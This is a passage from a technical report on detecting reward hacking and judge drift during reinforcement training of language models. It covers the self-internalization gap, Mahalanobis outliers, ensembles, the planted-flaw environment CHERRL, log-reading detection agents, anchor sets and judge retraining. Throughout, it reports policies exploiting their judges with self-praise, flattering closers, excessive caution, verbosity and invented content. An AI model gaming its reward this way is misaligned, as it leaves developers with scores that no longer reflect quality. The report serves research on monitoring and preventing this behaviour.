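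With $N = 300$ questions, $K = 10$ answers to each, and $\ell$ for the log-probability per token of answer $o_{ij}$, the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell_{\text{question}}(o_{ij}) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(o_{ij})\right].$$

The result is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy comes to write rubric-like answers without being shown the rubric. Suppose the answers' average log-probability per token is −0.50 with the rubric and −0.80 without it. The gap is −0.30, so the policy gives each token, on geometric average, about 74% as much probability without the rubric as with it. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.60, the gap shrinks to −0.10 and the share rises to about 90%.

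In the two runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap narrowed until the middle of training and then stalled or widened. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept narrowing until training ended. Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly. The timing is better evidence. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training judge's score was highest at or just before the last checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on two larger policies.

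| Policy size | Step where the panel's score peaked | Step where the gap was smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion | 400 | 325 |

Stopping where the gap was smallest would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best. Picking the checkpoint with the highest training score would have given one between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best. Both losses are small because the panel's score mostly levelled off after its peak in these runs. Judged by the panel's score, using the gap to decide when to stop would have avoided a lot of useless training but preserved little extra quality.

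The gap could also narrow because the answers written with the rubric got worse. To rule this out, the researchers had the panel grade with-rubric answers from ten checkpoints of each run with the weaker judge. The medical answers scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, and the science answers between 0.65 and 0.69. Even the untrained policy scored higher with the rubric than any trained checkpoint did without it. Longer answers don't explain the narrowing either. In the medical runs, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weaker judge and 2.8 times with the stronger one, yet the gap stopped narrowing in the run where they grew more.

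The measurement relies on the rubric to define a good answer. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept narrowing even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model's answers. So the gap can reveal a judge that misapplies the rubric, but probably not a rubric with the wrong criteria. The measurement also doesn't work with a reward model that returns only a single number, because there are no criteria to put in the prompt. The evidence comes from one training run per setting, all on medical or science questions. A peak can be identified only in hindsight, since with checkpoints 25 steps apart, several more are needed to distinguish a real turning point from a temporary fluctuation.

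### Outliers inside a reward model

A learned reward model first converts an answer into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and then converts that into a score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, looked for signs of divergence in the representation. They first had to build a reward model, InfoRM, whose representation was compact enough to be informative. Its training maximises

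$$I(S; Y) - \beta\, I(X; S \mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the text being compared, $Y$ is which answer people preferred, $S$ is the representation, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards the model for keeping what predicts the preference. The second penalises it for keeping anything else, and $\beta$ sets the price.

The test compares the policy's answers with those of the starting model. The starting model's answers give a mean representation $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. For a new answer with representation $s$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

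$$D^2 = (s - \mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu).$$

This measures distance in units of the usual variation in each direction. Suppose a representation has two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer 0.5 from the mean on the first number has a $D^2$ of 0.25, which is unremarkable. The same displacement on the second number gives a $D^2$ of 25.

If the starting model's representations follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, so each answer gets a p-value. With two dimensions, an answer whose $D^2$ is above 9.21 has a p-value below 0.01 and counts as an outlier. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's answers that are outliers.

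Miao and colleagues tracked MOP while training four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. When the reward came from an ordinary reward model, MOP started low and later rose sharply. Those policies' win rates against the starting model, judged by GPT-4, fell late in training. The policies had found their own ways to score well, including excessive caution and repetitive text, without anyone planting a flaw for them to exploit.

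InfoRM can serve as a monitor without supplying the reward. In those runs, an ordinary reward model trained the policy, and InfoRM was used only to check the outputs. A developer still has to build InfoRM, because outliers in the ordinary reward model's own representation were scattered and didn't reliably correspond to exploitative answers. The choice of distance also matters, because Euclidean and cosine distance failed to separate exploitative answers from the rest even in InfoRM's representation.

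The researchers' method for identifying exploitative answers is somewhat circular, because GPT-4 labelled the answers using a list of known symptoms such as overcaution, irrelevance and verbosity. GPT-4 would mislabel any exploit that fooled it, and GPT-4.1 has already overrated one policy that refused harmless requests.

Treating an outlier as a bad answer is also risky because MOP measures unfamiliarity. A policy that learns something valuable that the starting model could not do may produce outliers too, while a bad habit that was already common in the starting model's answers will look normal. The true rate of false flags is also probably higher than the nominal 1%, because Miao and colleagues discard extreme answers before fitting the normal distribution, which narrows the range of those that remain. A developer can easily check this by computing MOP on a fresh batch of answers from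 the starting model.

Miao and colleagues also tried subtracting the Mahalanobis distance from the reward. MOP then stayed low, as one would expect after training directly against it. GPT-4's preference for the resulting policies is better evidence that the subtraction helped.

### The policy's hidden states

A policy's hidden states, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next, may also carry information about quality. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared these states for pairs of answers. Two answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels, and this gap widened in the deeper layers. Answers with similar hidden states also got similar scores from a reward model.

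Hidden states are promising, but an alarm needs a quantity that keeps tracking quality when the score stops. A quantity that normally correlates with both might follow either one once they separate. Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, feeds hidden states into the reward model as an extra input and updates a small part of that model at every training step. It doesn't use the hidden states as an alarm.

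R2M worked well as a remedy. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and to 78.6% with a Llama policy. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests, the Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate was 28.4% with the usual frozen reward model and 34.5% with R2M. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, so the hidden states did contribute to the improvement.

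However, R2M's updates use no new human labels. For each prompt, the answer that the reward model scores highest is treated as the winner, and the one it scores lowest as the loser. If a policy has found an exploit that puts a bad answer on top, the update trains the reward model to score that answer even higher. The results suggest that this wasn't the main effect in these experiments, but the risk makes R2M poorly suited to detecting the reward model's errors.

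### When reward models disagree

An older idea is to train several reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random start, and track how much their scores differ. The scores should mostly be similar on text like the training data. On unfamiliar text, each model has to extrapolate and may do so differently, so a growing spread would suggest that the policy is producing text the models can't score reliably.

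The spread can't reveal an error that all the members share, just as a second metric can't if it shares the reward's errors. If the policy exploits such an error and raises every member's score by one point, the spread doesn't change. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors, such as a preference for long answers.

Miao and colleagues' experiments indirectly test whether disagreement among ensemble members is informative. They compared InfoRM with ensembles that combined their members' scores in three ways: the plain average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Only the plain average ignores disagreement. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM-trained policy to the policy trained with each ensemble on helpfulness prompts, so a lower figure means a better ensemble.

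| Starting model | Average | Lowest score | Penalty for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.2% | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.3% | 36.1% | 37.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 55.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 44.9% |

Penalising disagreement helped with Llama 2 but did harm with Mistral and Qwen. The same was true on the other three sets of prompts. If disagreement reliably marked overrated answers, penalising it shouldn't make the policy worse. It may do so because the ensemble members also disagree about good but unusual answers. The comparison doesn't test disagreement as an alarm, which would leave the reward unchanged, but it gives little reason to expect a reliable one.

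Miao and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found ensembles useful against reward hacking. One is *Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, and the evidence supports little beyond the claim in that title.

### A judge with a known flaw

Most of these signals are hard to test because nobody knows when divergence began in an ordinary run, so nobody can tell whether an alarm came early, late or for no reason. Wang and colleagues could date the onset because they planted bonuses for chosen features. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge grades the output against the rubric as usual, giving a clean score between 0 and 1. A second judge, based on the same Qwen3.5-27B model, only detects the chosen feature and triggers the bonus, which was 0.5 in the main experiments.

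Wang and colleagues planted four flaws, one at a time: a preference for particular words, for warm closing phrases, for self-praise, and for a rigid three-part format. They used each flaw in two GRPO training runs of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, one on instruction-following prompts and one on health questions. Six of these eight settings diverged. In the other two, the policy never exploited the preference for closing phrases on instruction-following prompts or for the three-part format on health questions. The researchers suspect that the policy produced those features too rarely there to discover that they raised its score.

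The onset is again the step where two measures both pass their thresholds: the gap between the reward and the clean score (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12) and the feature's frequency among top-scoring outputs (15%, 20%, 25% or 30%).

The gap is the average bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means that one output in five has earned it. Both conditions therefore measure how common the shortcut is, and both can be met while the clean score is still rising. An onset at step 100 means that the shortcut had spread by then, but quality may have fallen later, or not by much.

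| Planted preference | Prompts | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing phrases | Health | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

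On HealthBench, training with the clean judge raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policies that learned favoured words or closing phrases improved less, to 44.4 and 43.2, and the one that learned self-praise fell to 36.1. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, all three flawed runs ended below the starting model's 31.7. Some of this damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, where the self-praising instruction follower scored 10.5, slightly above the starting model's 10.3.

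The clean judge is itself a language model, so its score is only an estimate of true quality. Two of the researchers graded outputs from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. That is close enough for following a trend, but the "clean" score still includes any bias inherent in the clean judge.

### Which flaws a policy finds first

The last column of the table is an attempt to predict the order. An odds ratio compares how common a feature is in good outputs and in bad ones, using only the first 60 steps, before any policy had begun exploiting its flaw. With $p$ for the feature's frequency among outputs whose clean score exceeded 0.5, and $q$ for its frequency among the rest,

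$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}.$$

If 20% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones end with a warm closing phrase, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and their ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in good and bad outputs.

Features with higher ratios led to earlier divergence, without exception among the three runs on health questions and among the three on instructions. A plausible reason is that GRPO raises the probability of everything in a high-scoring output, so a phrase that tends to appear in good answers becomes more common even before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, so the policy had to learn to use it despite training pressure against it.

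Six runs are not many, though, and the robustness check supports the theory less than Wang and colleagues suggest. They repeated two of the runs, the format flaw on instructions and the word flaw on health questions, with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, and computed the ratio over both the first 30 steps and the first 60. In five of the six resulting comparisons, the format flaw had both the higher ratio and the later onset, although they report that lower ratios consistently went with later onsets. For the original format run, shortening the window from 60 steps to 30 raises the ratio from 0.86 to 1.01. That change is most of the gap between the ratio of a run with onset at step 301 and that of a run with onset at step 68. The two flaws come from different sets of prompts, so the theory may still hold within one task, but I would not use the ratio to predict when onset will occur.

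A developer could still use it to decide what to watch. Of the features that the judge might overrate, those already common in good answers are worth checking first.

The bonus size had a clearer effect. On health questions, the word flaw's onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. A natural bias worth a few hundredths of a point would presumably take much longer to show, so a short test run could miss it.

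Once the policy had found a flaw, use of that flaw usually rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The format flaw spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs at every bonus size. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. So the format spread slowly because the small policy had trouble producing it. A developer training a stronger policy might not have that much time.

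### Agents that read the training log

Wang and colleagues then tested detectors on the six diverging runs. Their own detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, is a language model with tools to sample outputs, count features and run Python. It receives each output with its training step, prompt, rubric and total score, but not the clean score or any hint about the flaw.

In the successful searches the researchers describe, the agent first compares outputs from early, middle and late in training and guesses what changed. It then counts that feature across checkpoints and samples more densely where the count climbs. On the health questions with the word flaw, for example, it noticed answers ending with "feel free", traced the phrase back through the log, and placed the onset at step 91, which matches the rule exactly.

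They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on several models, and with two simpler monitors. Each monitor receives three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, including the policy's written reasoning, and classifies each step by whether something is wrong. The first column below gives the total distance between the estimated and actual onsets. The second counts only the distance outside the range that the different thresholds allow.

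| Detector | Total error (steps) | Error outside the range | Runs missed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent (Qwen3.5-plus) | 120 | 11 | 0 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 | $0.46 |
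| Reasoning monitor | 217 in three runs | 172 | 3 | $0.003 |
| Reasoning monitor with scores | 300 in three runs | 255 | 3 | $0.003 |

Of the detection agent's 120 steps, 82 come from the format run, where the onset itself is vague. The first two rows use the same underlying model, so the search procedure accounts for the difference between them. Both simple monitors missed all three health runs, which makes sense because an offer to answer further questions looks harmless in any single reply. Only a comparison across checkpoints shows that nearly every reply now includes one. The monitors were also erratic. When the version without scores was repeated on the same run, its estimate typically shifted by more than 150 steps, compared with about 8 for the detection agent.

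Dating the onset accurately didn't always mean explaining it correctly. On the health run with self-praise, Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus was 14 steps off but attributed the problem to structured formatting, so a developer who acted on that diagnosis would have fixed the wrong thing. Some of the large errors may also be partly right. Claude Haiku dated the same run's onset to step 158 instead of 460 because it detected answers getting longer. If the supposedly clean judge gives higher scores to long answers, the growing length could have been a real exploit that nobody planted.

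The test doesn't measure false alarms. All six logs came from runs that had diverged, so an agent that always finds something suspicious would have lost no points. Suppose 20 of 100 training runs diverge, and an agent catches all 20 but also flags 30% of the healthy ones. It would raise 44 alarms, 24 of them false. The two CHERRL runs that never diverged would have been an obvious place to start measuring them.

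The agent also searched the logs after the fact, when it could compare early outputs with late ones. It is much easier to see at step 600 that a phrase began spreading at step 91 than to notice it at step 95. The estimated onset also depends heavily on how the logs are searched. In one development run, a different model compared only the first and last checkpoints. It correctly concluded that the policy was exploiting the judge, but dated the onset to step 631 instead of 116.

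The planted flaws were large, came one at a time, and mostly left traces that a program can count. Five of the researchers labelled 120 outputs without knowing which part of training they came from, and they agreed closely on whether the shortcut was present. A plausible false claim in a medical answer would be harder for both people and agents to spot.

### Testing the judge directly

A suspicion from the log still has to be checked, and the judge that supplies the reward can help. Researchers can add the suspect phrase to a set of ordinary answers, change nothing else, and have the same judge score both versions. If the additions raise the score without improving the answers, the judge is rewarding the phrase itself. In CHERRL, this test would recover the planted bonus of 0.5 almost exactly. Padded and flattering rewrites exposed biases in dialogue judges in the same way.

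Tests of this sort are called evaluator stress tests. Wang and colleagues cite work on them by Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), but note that it covers training without language models, or training directly on preference pairs, and not reinforcement training with rubrics. A stress test covers only the features that someone thinks to try. It shows what a judge would reward, while the log can show what the policy has learned, which isn't always the same.

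### What each signal demands

Checking the warning signs in this table takes few resources compared with training, except where it requires building InfoRM or an ensemble. Access is a bigger obstacle, because a team that trains through a commercial service may get outputs and scores but no probabilities or internal representations.

| Signal | Access and work needed | What could cause a false alarm | Tested on flaws nobody planted? |
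|---|---|---|---|
| Self-internalization gap | The policy's token probabilities and a rubric; 3,000 sampled answers per checkpoint | Random wobbles; neither run with the stronger judge gave an early alarm | Yes, in six runs |
| Outliers in InfoRM (MOP) | A specially trained reward model; one pass over the outputs | Good answers unlike the starting model's; about 1% of ordinary answers by design | Yes, with GPT-4 supplying the labels |
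| The policy's hidden states | The policy's internals and a reward model that can use them | Unknown | As a remedy, not as an alarm |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | Several reward models; one pass with each | Good but unusual answers | As part of the reward, with mixed results |
| Log-reading agent | Prompts, outputs and scores; about $0.05 per run | Harmless changes of style; rate unmeasured | No |
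| Stress test of the judge | The judge and pairs of edited answers | Edits that really do improve the answer | Yes for judges' biases, but not for dating an onset |

Of these signs, the self-internalization gap has the best evidence as a stopping signal for rubric-based training, mainly because Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with an outside panel both in runs that declined and in runs that didn't. For other kinds of reward, reading the log is the easiest place to start, provided someone checks the agent's reported findings.

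## How can judge drift be told apart from a change in the policy?

A warning sign in the training log is evidence of a change in the policy only if the judge has stayed the same. Suppose a run uses a commercial language model as its judge, and the average score drops overnight from 0.72 to 0.64. The policy may have got worse, or the provider may have replaced the judge with a stricter model under the same name.

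### Three causes of the same curve

Judge drift is a loss of agreement between a judge and the human standard over time. It can happen because the judge changes, for example when the provider updates the model or someone edits the grading prompt. In the self-rewarding translation runs, two judging prompts gave very different results. Drift can also happen when the judge stays the same but the policy starts writing outputs unlike those the developers tested the judge on. Developers may also retrain the judge on purpose as the policy improves. When the policy is its own judge, as in DeepSeek's V4 series, each training step can change both the policy and the judge.

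Researchers use "judge drift" to mean different things. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) uses it to mean a change in the judge. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use it to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases it grades have changed. A test for one kind can miss the other completely, so readers of a dashboard that shows "no judge drift" need to know which kind it tests for.

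### Fixed outputs with fixed labels

Li's method detects changes in the judge. Before monitoring starts, developers set aside an anchor set of outputs that people have already graded, and the current judge regularly rescores it. The outputs and their human grades never change, so a lasting shift in the anchor set's judge scores must come from the judge.

The invented scores below show how this separates the possible causes. Developers would have the first two columns throughout training, but the last one only if they paid for new human labels.

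| What happened | Judge's score, current outputs | Judge's score, anchors | Human score, current outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy got worse | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 0.62 |
| The judge became stricter | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| The policy found a flaw in the judge | 0.72 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 0.62 |

In the first row, the main score falls and the anchor score doesn't change, so the drop comes from the new outputs (or from the prompts, if those changed too). In the second row, both scores fall by 0.08, so the judge has changed. If it now scores all texts lower by the same amount, that explains the whole drop in the main score.

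The judge may not have become equally strict about all texts, though, so subtracting the change in the anchors' scores from the change in the main score gives only a rough answer. If the developers saved the earlier outputs, they can have the new judge score those as well. Suppose it gives 0.65 to the outputs that used to score 0.72. If the prompts are the same, the judge accounts for 0.07 of the 0.08 drop and the policy for 0.01.

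### A test that allows constant checking

Anchor scores vary from text to text, so developers need a rule for when a shift is large enough to matter. An ordinary significance test with a 5% error rate is designed for a single use. When Li repeated such a test on the latest anchor scores after every rescoring, it raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams of assistant answers in which nothing had changed.

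Li's alternative works like a series of bets. Let $y$ be the judge's score for an anchor and $h$ its human grade, both between 0 and 1. The rescaled gap between them is

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2},$$

and $q$ is the average gap for the original judge. A bet that the judge has become stricter starts with a wealth of 1. Each rescored anchor multiplies it by

$$1 + \lambda\,(q - g),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, chosen using only earlier results. A second bet, with the sign reversed, covers a judge that has become more lenient.

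If $q$ is 0.50 and $\lambda$ is 1, an anchor with a gap of 0.45 multiplies the wealth by 1.05, and one with a gap of 0.55 multiplies it by 0.95. As long as the judge is unchanged, the multipliers average 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the wealth in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Li ran ten bets on assistant answers (two for each of five grading criteria) and raised an alarm when the wealth in any of them reached 100. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, even if someone checks after every anchor.

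If the judge becomes stricter by 0.10, the average gap falls to 0.45. If every anchor showed exactly the same shift, the wealth with $\lambda = 2$ would grow by 10% per anchor and reach 100 after 49 anchors. Variation between anchors or a smaller shift makes this growth slower.

### What the anchors caught

Li tested the method on assistant answers and on summaries, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 outputs for each condition. The judge changed after the 300th output. It rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth output.

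In one experiment, replacing the original judge with a newer Gemini model raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. Rescoring the anchors detected the change in all 60 streams of assistant answers and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries, typically after about 500 more outputs. (A second tally for the assistant answers gives 97%, apparently because two alarms came before the change.) With 50 anchors, rescored only every 20 outputs, the change was detected in just 4 of the 60 streams of each kind. A small anchor set that shows no change is therefore weak evidence that the judge is the same.

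In another experiment, Li kept the same judge model but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work. Scores fell enough to set off the separate alarm on the main scores too, which looked like a decline in the product under evaluation. Li's rule attributes the drop to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or follows the main alarm within a set number of outputs. With a limit of 50 outputs, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 of 120 streams of assistant answers. With a limit of 300, it did so in 10. In half of the streams the product had also got worse, but the rule reports only the judge's change in such cases, because a changed judge can't be trusted to measure the product.

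Li designed the method for products already in use, where a falling score is the main worry. In reinforcement training, the policy changes at every step and a rising score is often the dangerous one, so the anchors carry over better than the rule for combining alarms. Rescoring 200 anchors at 20 checkpoints also adds only 4,000 gradings, about 0.4% of the roughly one million that the training judge performed in the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues.

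However, the average anchor score is not enough for GRPO, because it can stay the same while the judge changes how it ranks the outputs for a prompt. When the newer Gemini model replaced the original judge, the average correctness score for assistant answers moved by less than 0.01, but the two judges gave identical scores to only 70% of the answers. Their verbosity scores had a correlation of 0.46. Some of this disagreement may be random, since a single judge can score the same answer differently each time, so the original judge should score the anchors more than once before training. Including several graded outputs for each anchor prompt would also help developers check whether the judge still ranks them correctly.

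Li also points out that the anchors become outdated if people's idea of a good answer changes, and that pooling all topics makes the test less sensitive to a judge that has changed only on, say, answers about programming.

### A fixed judge and unfamiliar outputs

The third row of the table is the most dangerous case for training, and anchor scores stay flat in it because the anchors are old texts, unaffected by anything the policy learns to write. In Haosen Wang's mathematics runs, for example, the judges never changed, so anchor scores would have stayed flat while the judges accepted more and more wrong answers.

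To detect this, developers need fresh human labels on the policy's current outputs. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a small number of them in what they call a mean transport test:

1. Take outputs from the starting policy that have both judge scores and trusted labels, and fit a function $f$ that predicts the label from the score. It can also use other information, such as the output's length.
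2. Draw a random sample of outputs from the current policy and have people label them.
3. Average the difference between each label and its prediction.

With $Y_i$ for the label of output $i$, $S_i$ for its judge score and $X_i$ for the other information, the result is

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i - f(S_i, X_i)\right].$$

If the old relation between scores and labels still holds on average, the result should be close to zero. A negative result means the judge now overrates the policy, even after allowing for any bias it had at the start. The relation can change even when the prompts stay the same, because a policy that writes in a new style may trigger a bias that had little effect before.

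Suppose the function predicts an average label of 0.78 for the current policy, but people give 100 of its outputs an average of 0.66. The average difference is −0.12. If the differences for individual outputs have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is about −0.17 to −0.07, so the judge has almost certainly started to overrate the policy.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend roughly 50 to 200 labels per policy. With the same standard deviation, the margin of error is 0.07 for 50 labels and 0.035 for 200. That is enough to detect a large failure, but reliably detecting a bias of 0.02 would take about 1,200 labels. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. With twenty independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64%, so a team that tests every checkpoint needs a stricter threshold or a sequential test like Li's.

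Landesberg and Narayan tried the test on about 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They fitted the function to one Llama model's answers. It still held when they changed that model's random seed or its system prompt, and for a much larger Llama model. It failed for a model they had instructed to be unhelpful, whose answers the judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate programming test, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers by 0.065, so scores may also be inflated when the same model is both policy and judge.

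GPT-5, not people, produced the labels in the main experiment, so the test would have missed any error that GPT-5 shared with the cheaper judge. A deliberately unhelpful model is also an easy case, and none of the policies had been trained against the judge.

An average error near zero can hide errors that cancel out, for instance if the judge overrates long answers and underrates short ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest splitting the sample into ten groups by score and checking each one. The top group is especially important in reinforcement training because the policy is learning to write more outputs like the ones in it.

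### Calibration on the policy's own samples

A judge that returns probabilities allows a more detailed check. About 70% of the answers it rates as 70% likely to be correct should be correct. To compute the calibration error, one groups the answers by predicted probability, finds the gap between the average prediction and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 60 of 100 answers predicted at 0.9 are correct, and 20 of 100 predicted at 0.2 are correct, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, and the calibration error is 0.15.

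Developers usually measure this on a fixed benchmark. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* instead reports it for all 25,600 solutions that a policy wrote during a mathematics run. The reward judge, calibrated on answers from four other models and then frozen, had an error of 0.074. A second judge, built on the same language model but using its ordinary next-word probabilities, had an error of 0.141 in its own run. (Each judge graded the policy it was training, so the two figures come from different sets of solutions.)

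The direction and trend of a judge's error are better signs of divergence than its size. The first judge was slightly too harsh, with an average reward that stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, but the policy did not learn to exploit it.

The same frozen judge scored answers too high on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, giving an average reward of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers it judged correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout this run, so the likely cause is the harder problems rather than an exploit that spread during training. A change in the prompts can therefore make a fixed judge lose its calibration.

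This evidence comes from one run per reward, with a small policy and a judge that the researchers' own company built. The problems also had an answer key, which provided 25,600 correctness labels without human labeling. In translation or dialogue, people would have to label a sample at each checkpoint.

### When developers retrain the judge

Once fresh labels show that a judge has failed on the policy's new outputs, developers can use those labels to update it. Kleinkop and colleagues report that rewriting the judge's prompt this way can restore agreement with human ratings of customer-service conversations. They warn that a new prompt may fix known mistakes but cause others on cases the judge used to handle well. Developers can use an anchor set to detect these new mistakes. The anchor scores will probably move after any deliberate update, so developers need to check whether they agree with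 the human grades better or worse than before.

For learned reward models, the usual approach is iterated RLHF, which repeats the whole training cycle. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of it with small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" model, standing in for human raters, picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained a policy against it.

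In the first round, the gold score collapsed and ended below zero once the policy had moved far from the starting model. In later rounds, it stayed positive at the same distance, and the gap between the two scores shrank. The gains mostly levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The best recipe trained each reward model on data from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from the original model each time. When the policy instead continued from the previous round's version, it did not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better judge does not necessarily undo habits that a policy learned from a worse one, so a low score after the judge is retrained may be the new judge correctly penalising an old habit.

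In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried retraining for the translation of Chinese video subtitles. Their first reward model learned to tell GPT-4o's English translations from those of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they wanted to train, with 99.5% accuracy. When they trained the policy against it, the reward kept rising, but the policy began adding sentences that were not in the source. When GPT-4o scored the translations, the policy's first came closer to GPT-4o's own and then fell further behind. The reward model had learned to recognise the starting policy's translations, which the policy's later translations no longer resembled.

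RIVAL therefore alternates between training the reward model and training the policy. The reward model learns to distinguish the current policy's translations from GPT-4o's, with some older outputs mixed in, and the policy then trains against the updated reward model. The table shows the results for subtitles, where GPT-4o's score is an average over accuracy, completeness, coherence and style.

| Policy | GPT-4o's score | COMETKiwi |
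|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| First reward model | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| After one update of the reward model | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| After two updates | 3.53 | 66.49 |

The first update raised both GPT-4o's score and COMETKiwi's. After the second, GPT-4o's score fell while COMETKiwi's rose slightly. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences alone don't reliably steer training towards better translations. The reward model's task may also have become less useful. As the policy's translations get closer to GPT-4o's, the remaining differences are increasingly about style, but the reward model still learns to reward whatever separates the two. GPT-4o is also not a neutral evaluator, since it wrote the translations the policy was learning to match.

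The researchers then had the reward model predict BLEU scores as well. On Chinese-to-English texts from WMT, the policy's BLEU rose from 29.52 to 33.42 over the two updates, whereas it fell from 28.32 to 26.73 without the BLEU prediction. COMETKiwi scores rose in both cases. The researchers did not report results for this version on the subtitles, so it is unclear whether it would have prevented the drop there.

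### A common scale for different rounds

Retraining the judge also breaks the reward curve, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. The probability that a standard reward model gives to the first of two answers being better depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{first is better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R_2 - R_1}}.$$

Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the predicted probability that one answer is preferred to another, so two reward models can have different zero points. The spread of their scores can also differ, because a model trained on easy comparisons learns to put large gaps between answers. In RIVAL, each update also trains the reward model to score the current policy's translations below GPT-4o's, so a drop in reward at the start of a round would not be evidence that the policy had got worse.

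Wolf and colleagues rescale reward models' scores to an average of zero and a variance of one before comparing them. This works for comparing judges from different rounds only if both score the same texts. If each judge's scores were rescaled on its own round's outputs, every round would average zero, which would hide any progress.

The anchor set can supply the shared texts. Suppose the first judge's anchor scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, and it gives the first policy 3.0. The second judge's anchor scores have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and it gives the second policy 0.25. The raw reward has dropped from 3.0 to 0.25, but the policy's score has risen from 1.0 to 1.5 standard deviations above the judge's anchor mean.

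Even on this scale, the second policy may look better just because it exploits a flaw that only the second judge has. Showing that it is better requires an evaluator that stays the same across rounds. Wolf and colleagues used their gold model for this, and the RIVAL comparison used GPT-4o and COMETKiwi.

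## How should a training run be monitored, and what should follow an alarm?

An evaluator that stays the same throughout a run can show that the reward has stopped tracking quality, but not why. Finding the cause takes several measurements. Some use few enough resources to make at every step, while others use so many that developers can make them only two or three times per run. The plan below combines these measurements. It is not an established standard. Published experiments support most of its parts, but nobody has tested the whole plan.

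| When | Translation | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
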